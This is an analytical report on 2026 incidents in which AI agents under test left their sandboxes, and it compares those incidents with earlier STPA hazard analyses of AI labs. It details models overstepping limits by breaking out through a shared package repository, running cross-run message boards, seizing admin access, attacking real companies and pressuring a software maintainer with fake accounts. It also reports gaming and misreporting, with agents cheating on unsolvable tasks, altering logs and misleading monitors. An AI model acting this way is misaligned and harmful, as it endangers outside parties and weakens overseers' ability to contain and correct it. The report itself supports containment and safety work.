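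*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a far smaller system and is much more specific about enforcement. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. When a medical appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent might reveal the appointment to the user's colleagues while rescheduling. Doshi and colleagues used an adapted form of STPA to derive precise rules from such losses, including a ban on emails that contain details private from the recipient. They propose that software outside the agent should check every tool call before it runs, so that safety does not depend on the agent's cooperation. They then built a mathematical model of this arrangement. An automated search of the model quickly found leaks when the rules were absent,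 but with the rules in force it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length.

A lab could use the same approach for the tools inside a sandbox, but the guarantee would cover only the tools in the model and would depend on accurate labels for what each tool can do. If a package installer were labeled as reading from an internal server, a rule against contacting the internet would allow it to run, even if that server then contacted the internet on its behalf. The adapted method also goes from losses to requirements without a control structure, so the analyst has less reason to ask what each tool connects to.

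### Different analysts, different diagrams

Carlucci and colleagues regard differences between analysts as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. Their STPA differs from Mylius's, although both examine an agent that writes code inside an AI company. Mylius lists 14 entities and 18 hazards, while Carlucci and colleagues list three controllers and eight hazards. Each analysis lists six losses, most of which match, but only Mylius includes lost research productivity, and only Carlucci and colleagues include the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

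Their different aims explain some of this, because Mylius was mainly concerned with stolen code. But even Carlucci and colleagues treat sandboxing in two ways within one paper, as a separate controller in STECA and as part of a larger loop in STPA. An analyst could just as easily leave an ordinary component out of a diagram for reasons unrelated to its importance. A lab would therefore benefit from having several people draw the control structure separately and then discuss every component that only some of them included.

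Agreement between the analyses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers know each other's work. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the paper by Barrett and colleagues and the one by Carlucci and colleagues, and both teams thank Mylius for his advice.

They also depend on similar sources. Carlucci and colleagues had worried that public information would be too thin, but they found enough to build a plausible control structure and identify meaningful hazards. They could not learn from it whether labs work the way their documents describe. This is a particular problem for FRAM, whose users normally observe people at work because procedures and practice tend to differ. For example, a written procedure may require a person to approve every unusual command, but a busy engineer may approve them without reading them. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under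 imperfect conditions, so it is not suited to a model that deliberately works against its controls.

The documents also limit the analysis because they focus on recognised safeguards. They are unlikely to mention an internal package server until something has gone wrong with it, so even a skilled analyst working from them would probably miss it.

Labs need detailed diagrams to find hidden control points, but more detail also increases the risk that people will take a completed analysis as proof of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the frame that the analyst has drawn. Labs can reduce the risk by recording what each diagram omits. Carlucci and colleagues do this by listing the mechanisms they chose not to break down into parts, including sandboxing and access control.

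### Who should see the details

Outsiders could produce better analyses if labs disclosed more. Some of the missing information is structural, such as who owns the sandbox policy, and a lab could supply it by publishing a fuller description of its controls. Other information has to be measured regularly. Carlucci and colleagues suggest reporting how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules. SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to publish safety frameworks, but current regulation does not generally require this kind of operational data.

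A full list of sandbox exceptions is also a list of places to look for a way out. It could help an outside attacker or a model that came across it. Developers already avoid telling the models they monitor where the gaps are.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two tiers of disclosure. Public safety reports would contain totals or redacted figures. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a company under contract, would receive the complete data in confidence. Mylius suggests that governments could also use a lab's loss scenarios, shared confidentially, to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident.

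The two-tier proposal is a sensible compromise. If a lab published only the number of exceptions and their average age, readers could see whether old exceptions were piling up without learning where any of them led. The auditor could check the figures and look at the individual cases. But an auditor who relies on the lab's inventory will miss whatever the lab has missed. For example, the confidential data will omit the package repository's internet connection if nobody at the lab considers it an exception to the sandbox rules. The auditor would therefore also need permission to inspect the network configuration and question the engineers who maintain it.

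## The package repository in the 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet through the company's internal package repository and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Since May, agents in training had been using the same repository to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI's staff noticed some of this activity three times before the attack. The third time, they repaired the repository and then restarted the tests.

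### What the repository was for

OpenAI wanted the network controls in its research environment to address three risks: unauthorised outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little information about what each model did on the network. The package repository reduced containers' direct access to the outside, and OpenAI also expected it to be more reliable than public registries.

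This arrangement is sensible for employees, who will usually ask for access or do without if they can't open a website from a test machine. But the users here were agents, which may keep looking for a way to finish a task long after most employees would have stopped. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run a task that depended on online files, although the agent had no internet access. The repository was one of the few tools the agent could use, so it tried to get online through the repository. The attempt failed but left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the repository asking other agents for the file it needed.

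OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) points out that OpenAI isolated the agents but let all of them reach one shared component with network access, which he calls "just bad design".

Horatau's explanation, which is based on the design, accounts for more of what happened than an unknown flaw, which explains only how an agent got through the repository on a particular day. The design explains why a flaw in a package server was enough to put an agent on the internet, and why a different flaw in the same server later had the same result.

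### Why both kinds of isolation depended on it

The repository had a connection on each side of the boundary, so a sandbox was offline only as long as the repository fetched packages and did nothing else.

On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox, gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted the sandbox, and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. However, they did not stop requests that the repository made on an agent's behalf, so the agent then reached the internet through the repository.

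The repository also connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. An agent with the shared credential could leave a file where agents in other runs would find it. According to OpenAI, agents built their first message board this way without exploiting any vulnerability.

The repository showed which packages other runs were installing, so agents could notice each other even before they exchanged messages. This detail comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. As they understand it, the repository's makers did not design it to keep users from communicating. Programmers at an ordinary company would rarely need that protection. At OpenAI, the runs were isolated from each other only until an agent looked at the repository.

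In OpenAI's description of the design, the repository helps limit outside access but has no role in keeping runs separate. Nobody seems to have required it to keep its users apart, so it was a clear case of a hidden control point for isolation between runs.

### What staff noticed and what they decided

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
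|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the repository | An internal team observes an agent using the message board, and some of the disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the repository, and a monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research environment | Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
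| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the repository unavailable | Responders find signs of the compromise, take the repository offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
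| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity linked to the repository | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI links its models to the attack, blocks ExploitGym and removes the repository from the environment |

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The failure to act looks like the bigger problem, because some staff understood much of what was happening by 27 June. That day, responders found that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, so they had seen isolation fail both between agents and between the agents and the rest of the network.

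OpenAI has not explained why on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Tracing the alert to a test of hacking ability may have reassured the responders, because such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack.

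Another possibility is pressure to finish the tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This is only indirect evidence about 27 June, because the exchange took place earlier and concerned monitoring in general.

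The observation from late May also did not reach the leaders responsible for the response in July, who had to decide whether the repository was safe to use again. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence, and the significance of the communication between agents, "were not apparent" to them. In STPA's terms, these leaders were a controller that lacked feedback, so their process model left out the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June.

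Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training models in the same environment. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against*, compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to him, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the repository and to the messages earlier models had left there. This appears to be the internal research model that later drove most of the attack.

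The delay left a weakness open for a few extra weeks, and it also affected what the model learned. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including reaching an answer by a forbidden route. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their environment and shared data they were not supposed to share. The company thinks this experience probably made the model more likely to use the repository as a message board in July. Deleting the messages could not undo the training.

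### The repair and the restart

The outage of 4 July led responders to the compromise. The volume of agent activity had made the repository unavailable, and responders noticed signs of an intruder while restoring it. An agent that had used the repository less might have kept its access for longer.

The responders then took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the part of the software that contained the known flaw, and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the repository's maker. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed.

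Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt repository had been running for less than 47 hours.

The repair addressed how agents had abused the repository but left it connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, and all the runs still shared its storage. According to OpenAI, the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect, so nobody had set out to separate the runs. By the evening of 8 July, agents had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to use it, so removing the shared credential had not stopped runs from leaving messages.

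JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws a different lesson, that the speed of repair is now the most important factor in security. The company fixed the flaws that OpenAI reported, and it writes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs are valuable, especially for the many other organisations that use the same software, but nobody can patch a flaw before someone has found it, and in July the agents found the next one. JFrog's advice to "assume that any accessible resource will be found and used" is more useful for containment.

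OpenAI reports no alert that led it to the renewed activity until 19 July, eleven days after agents got back online. It had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it was made with hindsight and assumes that someone would have acted on the alert. On 27 June, an alert had led to a correct diagnosis, but the run continued.

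Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI had never seen a model solve 198 of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. On either account, impossible tasks gave hundreds of agents a reason to keep testing the few services they could reach.

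The shared storage also let agents use material that earlier agents had left in the repository. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found such material and used it to regain administrator access. The monitoring tool raised its alert at about midday, and responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The secrets they could read there included credentials for the sensors of the tool that was monitoring them.

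OpenAI learned of its part in the attack largely through Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's repository during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations.

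### What outside investigators could check

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate its key findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the models behaved.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI asked them back twice to look at more data, and they say the company was very forthcoming. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

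Their agreement with OpenAI covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

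The investigation therefore provides strong evidence that agents in separate runs cooperated through the repository. It does not explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June or establish whether the repair was adequate, and it cannot confirm that the new controls work. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the investigation's limits "terrifying". That is a little harsh, since the investigators stated those limits clearly, but the people most interested in containment have good reason to want a second investigation with a wider scope.

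The investigation also had limits within its scope. Many of the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their wording.

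In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record show something other than what had happened, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the difference matters to an analyst drawing a control structure, because a log that an agent can alter is a weaker form of feedback than the diagram suggests.

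### What OpenAI changed

The remedies give some indication of what had been enforcing containment before.

| What OpenAI changed or is changing | What containment had depended on |
|---|---|
| Removed the repository from the research container service | The repository fetching only packages, and agents not using it to communicate |
| Added a layer of network isolation at the sandbox and an independent one across the cluster | A network boundary that agents could get around through a shared service |
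| Isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still reach | Supporting services with weaker protection than the sandbox |
| Prevents workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries | Agents not obtaining administrator rights |
| Runs monitors of models' reasoning on evaluations as well as training | General security alerts and what staff happened to notice |
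| Lets responders end an experiment, and expects them to pause it when in doubt | The judgement of on-call staff, under less definite rules |

A company that has just had a public breach will strengthen many things at once, so not every change shows that an old control had failed. Removing the repository is the most informative change, because OpenAI had already tried a narrower repair that left the repository in place, and agents were online again within two days. But OpenAI also initially blocked outbound traffic from all the research containers and moved them into small virtual machines, so outsiders cannot tell how much each measure contributed.

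With the new network design, OpenAI wants to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. In fault tree terms, no single event should form a minimal cut set for a model's escape, which is presumably why OpenAI stresses that the two layers of isolation are independent.

Some workloads still need material from the internet, so the environment will continue to have a service connected to both sides of the boundary. High-risk workloads may use a cached internet service where a specific workflow requires it. Other workloads may have it fetch live pages if OpenAI approves their case. The company's earlier web cache shows why this service needs attention. OpenAI had provided the cache so that workloads could retrieve internet content. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used their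 permitted access to the cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, with access tokens that other people had left exposed.

OpenAI also warns that checking a boundary once is not enough. It writes that gaps often appear through a combination of seemingly unrelated changes, or when someone alters a system "that may not initially seem to be relevant to security". This is close to a description of a hidden control point. OpenAI's solution is to have its own models regularly attack the environment and report any way through. These tests could find a dependence that no engineer had thought of, but if one model fails to get out, a more capable model might still succeed.

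Stopping a run quickly requires both authority and technical means. On 23 July, after the attack, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models involved. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools that let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It also plans to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert in time.

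The new rules on authority reverse the burden of proof. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that agents were using the repository as a message board and a way into the network, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The company was still writing the severity criteria when it published its report in August, but said they may cover behaviours including unauthorised coordination between runs.

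## Other documented incidents and the components that failed in them

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, other organisations reported that models under test had also acted on the live internet without permission. Most of these models had no barrier to break, because somebody had left a connection open by mistake or provided one on purpose.

### Which cases were escapes

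Public accounts often describe all of these cases as escapes. The Next Web (2026) wrote in August that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "all escaped test environments". US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) referred to "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access" in a letter to Meta. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that conflating the cases "will lead to the wrong remediation".

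It is more useful to sort these incidents by what people had relied on to contain the model. A model may break a working barrier, use a path that somebody left open by mistake, or misuse access that its operators gave it deliberately. "Escape" suits the first case. People might also use it for the second, but it puts the emphasis on the model when the fault lies with whoever left the path open.

OpenAI's models escaped in July by exploiting flaws in the package repository. The table covers the other cases. Irregular and Frontier Security are companies that test AI models, and Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

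| Case | What had kept the model in | Who was responsible for it | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | A setting that was supposed to keep the environment offline | Irregular ran the environment, and Anthropic relied on it | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incidents in its first report and seven months after one it found later |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | The same | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
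| Meta's model at Irregular | The same | Irregular | Not public when Meta confirmed the case on 5 August |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Rules on outbound traffic | Disputed | Frontier Security, which made it public by early August |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at the AI Security Institute | An expectation that models would not misuse the internet | The institute | The institute's security team, up to three days later |

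### An open connection that neither company had checked

Anthropic began searching its records of past cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It suspended all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

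All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular. In such an exercise, the model must break into a fictional target on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had internet access.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it during the hour or so it was available, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,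 then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's July report does not give the number of runs that had an open connection, so this low rate does not show that an open connection is nearly harmless.

The main control that should have kept Claude offline was a configuration setting in an environment that one company ran and another relied on. Anthropic calls the error a "misconfiguration" and also attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. It acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Either company could have tested the connection by trying to load a public web page from inside the environment.

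In STPA's terms, both companies had the same wrong process model and no feedback to correct it. Dividing the work probably made the error harder to notice, since each company could assume the other had checked. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with customers, so the earlier process was presumably less clear.

The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Irregular says the real attacks were hard to spot in its logs among the expected hacking because they were rare and usually came hundreds of steps into a run.

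In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its July review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The four incidents occurred across seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could search on that scale, so smaller labs and testers may have similar incidents that they will never find.

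Anthropic's July report says that its models reached the internet "via an open path". The September account makes this less clear for Mythos 5, which got online with credentials it found during the exercise and, in Anthropic's words, "quickly exited its intended environment", which is closer to an escape. But Anthropic still attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration and does not describe any working barrier that the model defeated.

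### A prompt that depended on the same setting

The sentence about internet access in Anthropic's prompt described the environment but did not forbid anything, so it was not a second safeguard. If the environment had been offline, as the sentence said, the sentence would have made little difference to containment. But the environment was online, and the false description gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

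In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed the sentence, and called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that judgement in September, after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue with the task, and was reckless about possible harm.

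The correction doesn't change which component failed, because Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. But it makes a model's own restraint look less reliable as a backup. The research model stopped its attack without being told to, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

A model's false belief about its environment can also cause a monitor to miss an incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In this case, one wrong setting could defeat the prompt, the model's judgement and the monitor, which a lab might count as three safeguards. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block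 an action before it happens, did catch this behaviour, but the company built them after the July incidents and with this kind of behaviour in mind.

### Three labs and one testing company

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. According to OpenAI (2026), a model was again told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and it attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI writes that the incident "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape".

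Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta did not name the model. The news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this.

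Meta promised "a full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In her letter, Blunt Rochester asked the kind of questions an outsider would need answered: what exactly the misconfiguration was, when Meta detected the activity, whether anyone was monitoring the tests as they ran, and who at Meta can approve a test with reduced safeguards. She requested answers by 7 September.

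Irregular writes that the three labs' disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. In that scenario, the model plays an accomplice to a dishonest employee who wants data from the company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real internet domain.

This explanation fits the attacks on the company with the matching name, but not everything Anthropic describes. Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one of them depended on a matching name. If that is right, the fault lay in something that several scenarios shared, much as the two valves in the tank shared a compressor. Irregular says that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls and that it has fixed them, though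 CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular provided few details.

The invented company name came close to being a hidden control point. It was meant to make the exercise realistic, and in an offline environment it wouldn't matter if a real company had the same name. Once the environment was online, the name helped determine whom the model attacked. Irregular normally checks that its invented names are not in use, but the check missed this domain. A single check can also go out of date as people register new domains. Irregular now intends to check names continuously.

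### Anthropic's new rules for partners

By August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer, the environment's configuration. It had already begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in April, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. "What this work missed was evaluations," it writes, especially those run by other companies. The engineers had concentrated on Anthropic's own systems. A vendor's test environment contained none of Anthropic's sensitive data, but a model could still attack others from it.

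Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It has since resumed them under rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards.

| Rule for partners | What had happened before |
|---|---|
| Keep cyber tests offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Neither company knew that the environment was online |
| Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision | The companies found the open connection only after models had used it |
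| Confirm that the task can be solved | Claude looked for other targets when it could not reach the intended one |
| State what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions | The prompt said that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to search |
| Monitor each run continuously, and end it if the model goes out of scope | Anthropic found the incidents months later |

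Verification before each evaluation is probably the most valuable of these rules, because it takes little effort and would have exposed the fault. The rule about instructions is probably weaker. Anthropic tested it by returning Mythos 5 to points in its transcript just before harmful actions and adding a reminder to stay within scope. The model stopped in 90% of trials when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The seven runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the start of the prompt would have been far back in the transcript by the time it mattered.

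The rules allow some exceptions. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its scope.

Anthropic applies the same rules to its own tests, since open paths were not only a vendor's problem. When it searched recent transcripts from its internal evaluations, it found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, but none of these had led to a breach of systems outside the sandbox.

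### A disputed network setting in the Kimi K3 test

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also used an open network path, but it did not attack anyone. Frontier Security tested it in an environment built with Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The environment allowed some outbound traffic, including connections to the code-hosting site GitHub. According to The Next Web, Kimi noticed that it could reach GitHub and used it to cheat on the test. ComplexDiscovery rightly says this was not an escape.

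eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier Security called the access a leak in the sandbox, while the institute pointed to the responsibility of Inspect's users. The institute has a point, because the makers of a general tool can't know which connections a particular test needs. But testers may assume that software from a government safety institute blocks outside traffic by default. If neither side checks the network settings, everyone who runs tests with them depends on those settings for containment without realizing it.

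Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, argues that the case is worrying because anyone can download Kimi K3, whereas the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards. His concern about misuse is reasonable, but it has little bearing on which component should have kept the model offline.

### Internet access that the AI Security Institute had granted

The AI Security Institute ran cyber exercises 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press one of the people who maintain the project to approve it.

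Containment failed in this incident because the internet connection let the agents reach far more than the simulated networks that the AI Security Institute had meant them to attack. The institute says that this was not a sandbox escape. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

Keeping the agents within those limits depended mostly on their own restraint. OpenAI writes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. According to the institute, it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The catalyst tests at Moerdijk became outdated in much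 the same way. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the tests of hacking ability.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also contributed by leading agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise without going out of scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

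Isolation between runs also failed. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The institute discovered the activity much faster than Anthropic discovered its incidents, but it relied on general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran. The institute is now adding a real-time monitor that can block actions, tighter network controls for its cyber tests, and checks that tasks are solvable. Staff will also have to justify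 internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

A maintainer of the public project spotted the malicious code during an ordinary code review and refused to approve it, despite pressure from the fake accounts. The maintainer had no part in the institute's test, yet the review blocked that one action when none of the institute's own controls did.

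## Whether the published analyses pointed to the components that failed

Before the containment incidents of 2026 became public, two STPA studies had modelled work inside an AI company, one by Mylius in 2025 and a larger one by Carlucci and colleagues in June 2026. Both described failures of supervision that later happened. In the incidents, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package repository, and a testing company's network setting left other labs' models online. Neither study mentioned either of these components.

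### Three grades of match

The table compares what the two studies described with what the incident reports later disclosed. "Component named" means that a study mentions that kind of component, such as a package repository. "Class in the model" means that it includes the component's broader category, such as sandboxing. "Lapse described" means that it describes the human or procedural failure that let the problem arise or continue. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues made this comparison. It rests on a reading of the texts after the incidents, and another reader might grade some rows differently.

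| What went wrong in 2026 | Component named | Class in the model | Lapse described |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package repository gave agents a way online | No | Yes: sandboxing with restricted network access | Partly: no named owner for the sandbox's rules |
| Agents in separate runs exchanged messages through the repository | No | Yes: files that survive a memory reset; messages between agents | Yes: designers assume agents will use storage only for their tasks |
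| A setting at Irregular left test environments online | No | Yes: sandbox misconfiguration | Partly: no named owner for the sandbox's rules |
| OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June | Not applicable | Yes: the command to stop an agent | Yes: delayed shutdown |
| What staff saw in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July | Not applicable | Yes: feedback to the safety team | Yes: a signal lost on the way |
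| The AI Security Institute kept granting internet access as models improved | Yes: the internet | Yes: limits on what an agent may reach | Yes: safeguards that do not match a model's capabilities |

Neither study named any of the components that people had overlooked. The only component either named was the internet connection, which the AI Security Institute had granted deliberately.

The "class" column overstates what STPA contributed. Carlucci and colleagues based part of their study on a written description of a generic lab, compiled largely from the labs' own documents. That description lists sandbox misconfiguration as a condition under which a capable model could escape, and the risk that agents will message each other to get around limits on individual agents. Both entries are relevant, but the labs had already recognised these dangers, so STPA deserves little credit for them.

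There is a stronger case that Mylius's analysis pointed to the component in the second row. One of his hazards is that an agent creates unauthorised communication channels. In one scenario, an agent keeps notes in ordinary files, and he blames designers who assumed it would use the file system only for legitimate work. OpenAI's agents later used a different kind of storage and left notes for each other as well as for themselves, but the mistaken assumption was much the same.

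### How close the matches are

The delayed shutdown that Mylius describes has the same result as the decision of 27 June, but it is unclear whether the two have the same cause. Mylius attributes the delay partly to pressure to finish research, while OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the run continue.

On 27 June, the staff had the information and apparently saw no need to act. Carlucci and colleagues list a similar cause of a late stop command, in which a controller "accurately observes system behaviour" but has an idea of a threat that does not cover the harm in question. They give it less prominence than slow approval and a delayed warning, which they discuss at length but which do not fit 27 June.

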